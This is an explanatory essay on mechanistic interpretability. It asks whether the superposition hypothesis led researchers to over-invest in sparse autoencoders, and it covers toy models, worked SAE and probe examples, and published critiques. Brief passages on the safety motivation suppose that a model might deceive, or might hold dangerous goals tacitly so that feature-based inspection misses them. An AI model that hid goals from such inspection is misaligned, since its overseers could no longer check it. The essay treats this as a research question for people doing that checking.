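# Did the superposition story lead to over-investment in sparse autoencoders?

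## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the claim in dispute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can interpret. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of the case for them rests on superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if their representations overlap. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic demonstrated superposition in very small networks in 2022. Two groups applied SAEs to language models the following year, and by 2024 SAEs dominated the field. In March 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that SAEs had done worse than linear probes, a much simpler method, at detecting harmful requests. The team cut back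 its SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in SAEs.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's activations. A list with 512 entries marks a point in a 512-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a way of changing the entries together in fixed proportions, such as raising the first by two for every one the second is lowered. Some directions have a recognisable meaning. In the classic example, which uses word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for single words), subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". This suggests that one direction stands for gender and another for royalty.

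In some layers the model applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately, and researchers call those entries neurons. A neuron or direction that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. Some neurons are, such as those that detect curves in image models, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Other parts of a language model, such as the residual stream, have no natural neurons. The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. It would work just as well if someone rotated its coordinates and adjusted the weights to match,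 so there is little reason to expect a single entry to mean anything.

Researchers hope to find features instead. A feature is a property or concept that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but the word has no agreed exact definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would count as much as "cat". It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude properties that only the network has learned, such as a chemical structure that helps to predict how proteins fold. They leaned towards the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

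This vagueness makes interpretability methods hard to evaluate, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check their results against. Lewis Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of the various breeds, and whether "greyhound" is simpler or less simple than "dog".

### Superposition

Under the linear representation hypothesis, features are directions, and a network represents a token by adding up the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In superposition, a network uses these nearly perpendicular directions, so a layer could represent far more features than it has neurons.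 Because the directions overlap slightly, a feature that is present adds a faint false signal to the readout of any feature it overlaps with. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features in one dimension. Suppose that "is in French" adds 1 to a single number and "mentions a dog" subtracts 1. A decoder that treats a positive number as French and a negative number as a dog makes no mistakes as long as at most one feature is present. When both are present, they cancel out and the decoder detects neither. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, both occur together in one input in ten thousand, and the decoder accounts for about 99% of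 each feature's variance. If each occurs in 30% of inputs, the figure falls to 57%. A purely linear decoder, which can only rescale the number and add a constant, accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are. Storage in this example therefore depends on sparsity and a nonlinear readout, both of which are built into the SAE.

Researchers often treat polysemantic neurons as a symptom of superposition, but a network can have polysemantic neurons without it. Shi and colleagues give a geometric example. If two features each have their own neuron and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues found another cause in the way language models learn. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four mutually exclusive features that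 each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) is about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the error drops to about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, and by their account superposition plays no part. Polysemantic neurons in real networks are thus weaker evidence for superposition than they may appear.

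Superposition in this narrow sense implies nothing about whether people can understand the features. The superposition story is a more ambitious account that spread along with it, in which networks consist of many sparse, linear, human-readable features packed in superposition, and a large enough dictionary of directions can unpack them.

Lewis Smith separates this into several hypotheses. The weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which Smith regards as well supported, is that networks represent some things as directions. The strong version is that they represent everything this way. A further assumption, which could be false even if the rest were true, is that each direction means something a person could understand in isolation. For example, a network might use a direction for something like a program's loop counter, which has a clear role in the computation but corresponds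 to nothing in the input or output text.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes activations from one place in a trained model and learns a dictionary of directions from which to rebuild them. In its simplest form it consists of two equations and a loss, the quantity that training reduces:

```
encoder:         f  = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)
reconstruction:  x' = W_d f + b_d
loss:            (squared distance between x and x') + λ × (sum of the entries of f)
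```

Here x is the list of activations and f is a longer list with one entry for each direction in the dictionary. The encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each entry of f by its direction, a column of W_d, and adds everything up. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets, b_e and b_d. The last term of the loss is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight.

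Researchers call the dictionary entries latents. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) explains that many prefer this word because "feature" already refers to several ideas. A latent is part of the SAE, and a researcher has to show whether it matches a feature of the model.

The dictionary usually has many more entries than the activations have dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents, trained on 8 billion activation vectors. With more entries than dimensions, a dictionary can rebuild any activation exactly in infinitely many ways, and the penalty selects among them. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high λ leaves few latents active but loses information, while a low λ preserves the information but makes the latents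 harder to interpret.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of nonzero latents per input. The simple SAE does not minimise L0 directly, because a count changes in whole steps and so provides no useful gradient for training. It penalises the sum of the latents instead. Some later designs drop this penalty and control the count directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k largest latents on each input.

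In a small example, the activations have two entries and the SAE has three latents, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder and decoder both use these directions, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). The offsets are zero and λ is 0.1.

For the activation (3, 0), the encoder computes 3, 0 and −1.8, and ReLU turns this into f = (3, 0, 0). One latent is active, so L0 is 1. The reconstruction is exactly (3, 0), so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The latent values (3.6, 0.8, 1) would also rebuild (3, 0) exactly, because the extra amounts cancel out. That solution has an L0 of 3 and a loss of 0.54, which is higher only because of the penalty.

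The same SAE recovers any of its three directions perfectly when only that direction is present, although the space has just two dimensions. It can make errors when features are present together. If the first feature has strength 3 and the third has strength 2, the activation is (1.8, −1.6). The encoder returns 1.8 for the first feature and only 0.2 for the third. The reconstruction is (1.68, −0.16), with a squared error of about 2.09. A real SAE works in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where directions can overlap far less, and training tunes the encoder to reduce these errors.

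The penalty also introduces an error by shrinking the values of active latents. In the first example, the loss would be slightly lower if the active latent were 2.95 instead of the correct 3. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, list this shrinkage among the reasons researchers designed alternatives to the L1 penalty.

The procedure does not specify which concepts to look for. The autoencoder is trained on activations from unlabelled text, and afterwards a person or another language model reads the passages on which a latent is active and writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored these descriptions by having a language model use them to predict how active each latent would be on other text, then correlating the predictions with the actual activity. Among the first five latents in one of their dictionaries,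 a latent for the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. One for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one supposedly for actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activity. On average, their latents still scored better than neurons and the other decompositions they tried, although the advantage shrank in later layers.

### Linear probes, AUROC and steering

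A linear probe has a narrower job, which is to detect one chosen concept. It computes

```
p = sigmoid(w · x + b)
```

where w holds one weight for each entry of the activation, b is an offset, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. With w = (1, −0.5) and b = −1, the activation (3, 0) gives sigmoid(2), or about 0.88, and the activation (0, 2) gives sigmoid(−2), or about 0.12. To train a probe, a researcher collects examples, labels each one as having the concept or lacking it, and fits w and b to the labels. On a layer of 512 neurons a probe has 513 numbers to learn. The two matrices of Bricken and colleagues' largest dictionary for such a layer hold about 134 million.

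Probes and SAEs both look for directions, but a probe needs labels for its concept and finds one direction, while an SAE needs no labels and finds thousands of unnamed directions. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes can find only concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to label. Probes also detect correlation, so a probe may succeed with a direction that the model never uses. SAE latents can have the same problem because, as Lamsiyah and colleagues note, a useful predictor need not be a variable in the model's own computation. A failed probe also doesn't prove that a concept is missing. In the example of French and the dog, the information is present, but a linear readout recovers only half of it.

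Researchers can also combine the two tools by training a classifier on an SAE's latents instead of the raw activations. A classifier limited to k latents is called a k-sparse probe. Comparing it with an ordinary probe trained on the same labels tests whether the SAE's dictionary helps with that task. Such comparisons often use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

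Steering means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, or removing one, while it runs. The direction can come from an SAE latent, a probe, or the difference between the average activations on two sets of texts. If a researcher edits an SAE latent and then feeds the model the SAE's reconstruction, the model also loses everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect combines the edit with that loss. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference that the edit makes and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged.

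### The charge in four premises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, the Google DeepMind team, worded their charge cautiously. They speculated that the interpretability community was "somewhat over invested in SAEs". To hold the superposition story responsible, a critic needs a longer argument:

1. The superposition story suggested more than its evidence supported.
2. The story, rather than results or convenience, drew people to SAEs.
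3. SAEs returned less than the effort spent on them warranted.
4. Other uses of that effort would have returned more.

Premises 3 and 4 together make the case that there was over-investment. Neither is enough alone, since a disappointing tool may still have been the best one available, and a successful tool may still have crowded out something better. Premises 1 and 2 make the case that the superposition story caused it. If SAEs disappointed and better projects had too few people, but researchers had chosen SAEs mainly because the work was easy to start, the field would have over-invested for reasons that had little to do with superposition. An overstated theory can also lead people to a good tool.

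The first premise depends on which version of the story a critic has in mind. Few people deny that networks represent some concepts as directions. The stronger version is easier to challenge, but Lewis Smith concedes that it is unclear how strongly any individual researcher held it. Smith argues that certain research plans, such as enumerating all of a model's features and checking whether each is safe, made sense only if the stronger version was true.

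A critic of the field and an admirer can agree on much of the second premise. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) presents the same history, in which the exploration of superposition led to SAEs, as a case study in how well-posed ideas can change the way a field thinks. That is the causal link the premise needs, though the paper counts it as a success. Lewis Smith recalls that people were excited about the toy models, and that SAEs then seemed to find interpretable features almost by magic, which felt like a validation of the theory. Anyone who took up SAEs at that point was responding to both the story and the results, which makes it difficult to separate their influence.

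Adrià Garriga-Alonso, an interpretability researcher, puts more weight on other causes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*. One is that Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind report, mentored many young researchers. Another is Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic turned up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge until its model talked about the bridge constantly.

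With the third premise, the argument is largely about what should count as a return. In a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate four things that an SAE might achieve:

- recovering a known underlying structure, where one exists to compare with;
- yielding latents whose descriptions predict when they are active or what they do;
- identifying computations that the original model really performs;
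- improving performance on a stated task.

Success at one use of SAEs does not guarantee success at another. For example, a latent may be useful for steering a model even though the researcher's account of its role in the model is wrong. The Google DeepMind team judged SAEs by their performance on a task, compared with baselines, the simpler methods that a new method must beat to be worth using. The team reasoned that if SAEs were making progress toward the field's ambitious goals, they should already make something new possible. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, reject that choice of test. They accept that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but argue that SAEs are especially powerful for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

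The fourth premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns work that nobody did. The evidence has to be indirect, such as what other methods achieved with fewer people. The premise also depends on what the people who trained SAEs would have done otherwise. Some might have built better probes, some might have studied networks in other ways, and some might not have entered the field at all.

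### Two kinds of over-investment

A research programme can look like a mistake afterwards and still have been a reasonable bet. Suppose a programme takes 8 units of effort and has a 10% chance of a result worth 100 and a 90% chance of a result worth 2. Its expected value is 11.8, so it is worth starting, even though it will end in a loss nine times out of ten. A critic can show over-investment in hindsight by pointing to the loss and to something better that the same effort would have produced. But to show that researchers over-invested given what they knew at the time, the critic must argue that the 10% estimate was already too optimistic, or that too many teams were pursuing the programme when each additional team barely improved the odds.

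Smith and colleagues mostly make the first kind of charge. They wrote that the large investment was "most justified under the hopes" that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability, and that this now seemed less likely. They were judging how much the field should keep investing in SAEs given the new evidence, and they left open whether the original hopes were reasonable.

Lewis Smith's essay is better evidence about what people could have known, because it appeared in August 2024, seven months before the Google DeepMind report on which Smith was first author. In it, Smith argued that the strong version of the story was probably untrue and noted that "quite a large pool of the available talent and resources" in the field had already gone into finding linear features. But Smith was working on SAEs at the time and wrote that they could be a useful direction even if the strong version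 was false. A well-informed sceptic in 2024 could therefore doubt the theory without concluding that the work should stop. Smith later thought the essay should have been more confident, and described its hedging as a way to avoid writing a post on why SAEs were doomed.

SAEs could be useful and still have received too much investment, because the charge of over-investment concerns the last portion of the effort. The first few teams to train SAEs may have produced benefits worth many times their effort, while the twentieth added little. Smith and colleagues said explicitly that they did not consider SAEs useless, and they had found them fairly helpful for spotting flaws in their own datasets. To answer the charge, a defender has to show that the benefits of SAEs were large enough to justify the field's total effort, not just name something that SAEs do well.

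Several people in the debate accept only part of the argument. Lewis Smith endorses the first premise. In a later review, he also calls the path from toy models to SAEs "genuinely quite great science", because the theory led to a prediction that the tool then seemed to confirm, but he leaves open whether SAEs were worth developing. Peng and colleagues accept the negative results that critics cite for the third premise but dispute the conclusion.

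Garriga-Alonso goes furthest in combining agreement with dissent. Garriga-Alonso accepts that there was a bubble and reports getting no help at all from SAEs in research, but still calls the retreat from them an overcorrection, arguing that finding the concepts a language model uses is the only way to fully understand how it thinks, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far. Anyone who believes this will reject the fourth premise almost regardless of how SAEs score against probes, because probes were never an alternative way to reach that understanding.

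## What the toy models showed and what was inferred from them

It is hard to check whether superposition happens in a language model because the model's true features are unknown. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had defined. Each network had to compress the data through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The researchers could then see from the weights which features each network had kept and in which directions it stored them.

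### A network with too little room

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has m hidden dimensions, fewer than n, and computes:

```
hidden layer:  h  = W x
output:        x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)
loss:          sum over features of I_i (x_i − x'_i)², averaged over inputs
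```

Each feature's column in W is the direction the network uses for it. To read a feature back, the network takes the dot product of h with that column, adds an offset from b and applies the ReLU. The importance I_i sets how much an error on feature i counts. In a network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy ear would have high importance. The matrix WᵀW holds all the interference. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount that feature j adds to the readout of feature i.

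In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, where each feature was 30% less important than the one before. They also trained a linear version without the ReLU. It stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the data. The ReLU network did the same when every feature was always present, but it stored more than five when the data was sparser. The less important features went into superposition first, in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions.

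The ReLU makes the difference because it changes how interference affects the loss. In the linear network, each stored feature lowers the loss, and the squared overlap between each pair raises it. Because the overlap is squared, negative overlap raises the loss as much as positive overlap does. The benefit of storing an extra feature never outweighs the increase from overlap. In the ReLU network, negative interference doesn't raise the loss when only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets it to zero. A slightly negative offset can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

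### Two features in one dimension

The example of French and the dog is the smallest case of this, and its errors are easy to work out. Suppose each of two features is on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of the other. The network has one hidden dimension and gives the features weights of 1 and −1, so h = x₁ − x₂. Its outputs are ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

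As before, the readouts are correct unless both features are on. Then h is 0, both features appear absent, and the squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. This happens with probability p², so the expected error is 2p².

The network could instead use its only dimension for the first feature and ignore the second. It would then make an error of 1 whenever the second feature was on, for an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.05 if the network drops a feature and 0.005 if it stores both. Without the ReLU, storing both would be worse than dropping one, because a single active feature would make the output for the other −1 instead of 0, and the expected error would be 2p.

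| Chance that each feature is on | Drop one (p) | Store both with ReLU (2p²) | Store both without ReLU (2p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.72 | 1.20 |

Storing both features is better than dropping one whenever p is below one half. The threshold falls to one third if the network uses its offset to guess the average value, p, for the dropped feature, which reduces the loss from dropping it to p(1 − p). The threshold also falls if the second feature is less important. If errors on it count only a tenth as much, the loss is 0.1p from dropping it and 1.1p² from storing both, so storing both is better only when p is below about 9%.

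Rare features can still be poorly suited to share a dimension if they tend to occur together. Suppose two features are each on in 5% of inputs, and both are on in 3%. Storing both then gives a loss of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for dropping one. Many features of real text are correlated, so a calculation that assumes independence may overstate how much a real network can superpose related features.

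Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training ten networks at each combination of sparsity and importance and comparing the results with a formula. As the features became rarer, the best weight for the second feature jumped from 0 to −1 rather than changing gradually, which they called a phase change. Tom McGrath, a DeepMind researcher who reproduced the main results, solved the two-feature case exactly and found a solution that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are common and important, the network may give them similar weights and no longer distinguish them.

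### Pentagons, computation and capacity

Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features at right angles when the data was dense, four features in two opposite pairs at 80% sparsity, and all five as a pentagon at 90%. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the readout of each neighbour and −0.81 to the readouts of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative values. Making the directions about 20% longer and adding an offset of about −0.45 cancels the positive ones while keeping the active feature's readout at exactly 1. Two dimensions can therefore hold five on/off features without error if only one is on at a time.

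Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature got by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of all the features' squared projections onto that direction, including its own. In an equilateral triangle of unit directions, each direction has a dot product of −0.5 with each of the other two, so each feature gets 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions that matched known shapes: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism. They wrote that this seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model.

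Storing features in superposition would be of limited interest if a network had to unpack them before using them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so it could handle only 20 features. On sparse data, the trained networks used polysemantic neurons to work on more than 20. From this, Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that real networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

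"Toy Models of Superposition" also derived a limit on capacity. A space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but the network must also be able to recover the features stored along them. The paper used results from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show that for a fixed sparsity the number of recoverable features grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. By its formula, the limit is nearly seven times higher when each feature appears in 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%.

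Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results before publication, and others did so later. Redwood's team found that the conditions under which superposition occurs are quite different with other activation functions. Few researchers dispute that superposition occurs in networks of this kind.

### What its discoverers hoped for

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. They expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over, but were much less sure about the geometry and the way the networks learned.

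"Toy Models of Superposition" was motivated by safety, specifically the hope of being able to show that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. It presented the ability to list all of a model's features as a promising tool for this, because someone with such a list could look for dangers that nobody had thought to test for. It called any method that made such a list possible a solution to superposition.

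Even a complete list of a model's features would not have been enough to show that the model was safe. *Toy Models of Superposition* pointed out in a footnote that a model which understands the world will have a feature for deception, as it will for other unpleasant things. A safety argument would have to show something subtler, such as that deception features play no part in certain circuits (connected groups of features that carry out a computation). Superposition complicates this step too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied connections that arise between features only because they share space, and called them a central issue for reasoning about a whole model and not just explaining its behaviour on one example.

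An SAE was also only one of the possible solutions. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches:

- train models that have no superposition;
- find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training;
- change the model enough to make those directions easier to find.

The second approach became the SAE programme. It would not affect the model's performance, but "Toy Models of Superposition" listed several disadvantages. Nobody would know how many features to look for, and training would not push the model towards a form that was easier to decode. The engineering problem was also enormous. The paper's example for a large language model was a table of activations with millions of columns and billions of rows, which researchers might have to expand a thousandfold or more. The paper said that all three approaches began to look very difficult at that scale.

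The first approach also had some early support. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer found ways to train monosemantic toy models, and reported that in at least some limits this might not hurt performance. The toy results therefore gave researchers a reason to work on superposition, but no particular reason to choose SAEs over other methods.

### From toy networks to sparse autoencoders

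The argument that leads from these experiments to SAEs needs five steps:

1. Toy networks store features in superposition.
2. Real language models do too.
3. Most of what real models represent consists of sparse features stored as directions.
4. A sparse dictionary trained on a model's activations recovers those features.
5. People can understand the recovered features and do something useful with them.

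The 2022 paper's experiments directly support only the claim about toy networks. If each of the other four claims has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the whole argument has only about a 41% chance of being correct.

Elhage and colleagues' evidence for superposition in real models was that it fit earlier observations. Real networks have polysemantic neurons, often in the same layer as monosemantic ones. The image network InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in later layers, where one would expect features to be rarer. In language models, neurons in the first layer are often extremely polysemantic, which would make sense if they distinguish between rare meanings of a word, such as "die" in English and German. The toy models predict all of this, but polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

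*Case Study*, a web page that grades the evidence for superposition, rates the theory as validated in toy models and somewhere between "proposed" and "causally suggestive" in real ones. In a toy model, researchers can remove one feature's direction and check that the model loses that feature while the others show only the predicted interference. No equivalent set of measurements exists for a language model. The page also says that the success of SAEs is consistent with superposition but does not confirm it, since SAEs could work for other reasons. It adds that later SAE papers sometimes treated superposition as settled. It is particularly weak evidence that SAEs find more features than a layer has neurons, though this is commonly cited, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

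The toy experiments could not test whether real models mostly use sparse features stored as directions, because Elhage and colleagues built sparse features into the data. They had sensible reasons to expect many sparse features in language models, since most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King and a model seems to know about more people than it has neurons. But this evidence does not establish how much of a model's computation such features account for.

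The evidence that features are directions comes from elsewhere, and some of it is good. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda describes a test involving Othello, a board game played with black and white pieces. Researchers had trained a small language model on lists of legal moves and found that it kept track of the board. A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square, but linear probes could not, which looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage's co-author Chris Olah suggested that the model might be using a different set of features. Nanda found that the model, which played both colours, represented each square as "mine" or "my opponent's" instead of "black" or "white". A linear probe could read those features, and editing them changed the model's moves in the expected way.

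This result was impressive because the hypothesis correctly predicted something that went against the evidence at the time. It also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute. When a linear probe fails, a supporter can always propose that the researcher looked for the wrong features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

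"Toy Models of Superposition" also considers how a network might store information without using directions. One number can hold two others if the network rounds the first down and stores the second in the remaining digits. For example, 0.37 rounds down to 0.3, and appending the digits of 0.52 gives 0.352, from which a decoder can recover 0.3 and 0.52. The paper argues that networks probably don't do this often, because they would have to unpack the numbers before using them, and the scheme seems hard to learn and takes many neurons. It describes part of this reasoning as intuition.

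The original experiments did not involve an SAE, so they did not test whether a sparse dictionary can recover the features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the company Conjecture, tested this soon afterwards and reported their results in another comment on the paper. They generated artificial data by combining known features and trained an SAE with an L1 penalty on it. The latents it learned were almost identical to the true features. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, possibly because the SAEs were too small or had not trained for long enough. Elhage and colleagues later updated their paper to say that the prospects for this kind of method seemed "quite optimistic". But the artificial data was sparse and linear by construction, so the experiment showed that an SAE can find such features if they exist, without showing whether a language model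 is made of them.

The toy models use random numbers with no meaning as features, so they are not evidence about whether people can understand what an SAE finds. The hope that real features would make sense to people came from earlier work on image models and word embeddings, and later from SAEs themselves.

### Smith's case against the strong version

Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* attacks claims about what real models represent and whether people can understand those representations. Smith accepts the weak linear representation hypothesis but not the strong one, that all or nearly all features are directions. Smith also disputes what the essay calls the monosemanticity assumption, that a person could understand each direction in isolation.

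Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a network could work entirely with understandable concepts but store some of them in a format other than directions. But together, the strong version and the monosemanticity assumption imply that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model, a conclusion Smith wants to resist.

Smith first objects that although researchers have found many directions with clear meanings, this doesn't show that models represent everything as directions. The problem is worse than an ordinary small sample, because a method that can return only directions can't find a counterexample by itself.

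Smith also doubts that a bigger dictionary is necessarily better. A model might, for example, represent coloured shapes using six true features, with three directions for colour (red, blue and green) and three for shape (circle, triangle and square). It would represent a red circle by adding "red" and "circle". An SAE with enough latents could instead learn one for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle" and "blue square". Each latent would have a clear meaning, but the dictionary would not show that the model treats colour and shape separately.

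The SAE's loss can be lower for the nine-latent dictionary. Suppose that all six directions are at right angles to each other, that every direction in the dictionary has length 1, and that colour and shape are each present with strength 1. The six-latent dictionary represents a red circle with two latents of strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The nine-latent dictionary uses a single "red circle" latent, which points halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, so the nine-latent one has the lower loss. It would also score better under a design that counts active latents, since it uses one instead of two.

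Smith's example assumes that the six attributes are the true features, which may be unclear in a real model. Adding up the four attributes of a picture with a red triangle and a blue square gives the same result as for one with a blue triangle and a red square. A network that needs to tell the two pictures apart must therefore represent something about which colour goes with which shape. Elhage and colleagues left this binding problem aside, and *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) is about how mechanisms for combining features might affect the search for interpretable ones. Some combinations might therefore be real features. Researchers can't tell which ones from a list of interpretable latents, so they have to examine how the model uses them.

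The example also makes it hard to judge progress by the number of latents. Smith notes that an SAE with unlimited width could learn one latent for each piece of training data, which would explain nothing. Smith compares this to a Borges character with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and cannot understand why that is the opposite of a number system. Language models improve as they get larger, and Smith suspects this encouraged people to expect the same from SAEs without asking whether the same conditions applied.

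Smith's objection to the monosemanticity assumption is partly about labelling latents from the texts that activate them most strongly. While studying how small models handle grammar, Smith found latents that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but in the texts that activated them most, many of them appeared to have a more specific role. Smith argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it, so a label based on its strongest examples may miss what it does in a particular circuit.

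The deepest objection is that a network may know things without storing them as features. Smith takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations, such as a number in a spreadsheet, from tacit ones, which exist only in the way a system behaves. A chess player probably has an explicit picture of the board. But if the player also needed an explicit rule for using that picture, and another for using the rule, the rules would never end, so at some point the system must act without one. A network could move knights correctly because of its circuits, without having a feature for the rule about knights.

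AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, is a clearer case. It evaluates positions with a neural network, from which researchers can read some of its judgements, but it also searches through possible continuations. Smith argues that if it prefers a move because of a search 200 moves deep, the reasons may not exist in any one place, even though the program has a variable for the decision. Similarly, many animals spread their genes effectively without representing that goal internally.

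If dangerous goals can be tacit, a complete catalogue of features could omit them. This matters most for the plan to make models safe by listing everything they represent. The essay shows that this plan assumes dangerous goals are represented explicitly, which nobody had established. It does not show that any important goal in a language model is tacit, and Smith admits that language models probably don't contain a literal tree search. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a later talk on the history of the field, goes further and proposes that a network's basic units are its mechanisms and that features are by-products of those mechanisms.

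Smith warned that, with so much of the field's effort resting on these assumptions, researchers needed to be clear about "the exact bet we are making". One reader agreed in the comments and complained that too few people were looking for new theories, writing that "too many eggs are falling in the same basket". Neither tried to estimate how much investment would have been right.

### Did anyone believe it, and did SAEs need it?

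One could reply that few people held the strong version, and there is some evidence for this. Elhage and colleagues hedged their claims about real networks, and the safety plan also came with warnings. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described a complete set of features as a possible starting point for claims about everything a model might do, but called this "a vague, highly speculative idea" with a significant chance of failure.

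The general idea of linear representation was popular, but it is hard to tell how many people believed the strong version, which allows no exceptions, because they rarely said which version they meant. Veitch (2023), in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, called the linear representation hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and found at least three different ideas behind the phrase. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* states the hypothesis as the claim that networks encode information as a sum of feature vectors. Taken literally, this is close to the strong version, but the paper doesn't specify whether it means all information or only some.

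Smith's better evidence is how researchers reasoned. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which Smith cites as an expression of the strong view, Olah discussed an SAE that had found 13 million features. These included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude had also learned about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah reckoned each neighbourhood must have at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features still to find. As Smith points out, this kind of inference works only if a model needs a separate direction for each thing it has learned. If it can store some knowledge tacitly or build it from combinations, the missing features may not exist.

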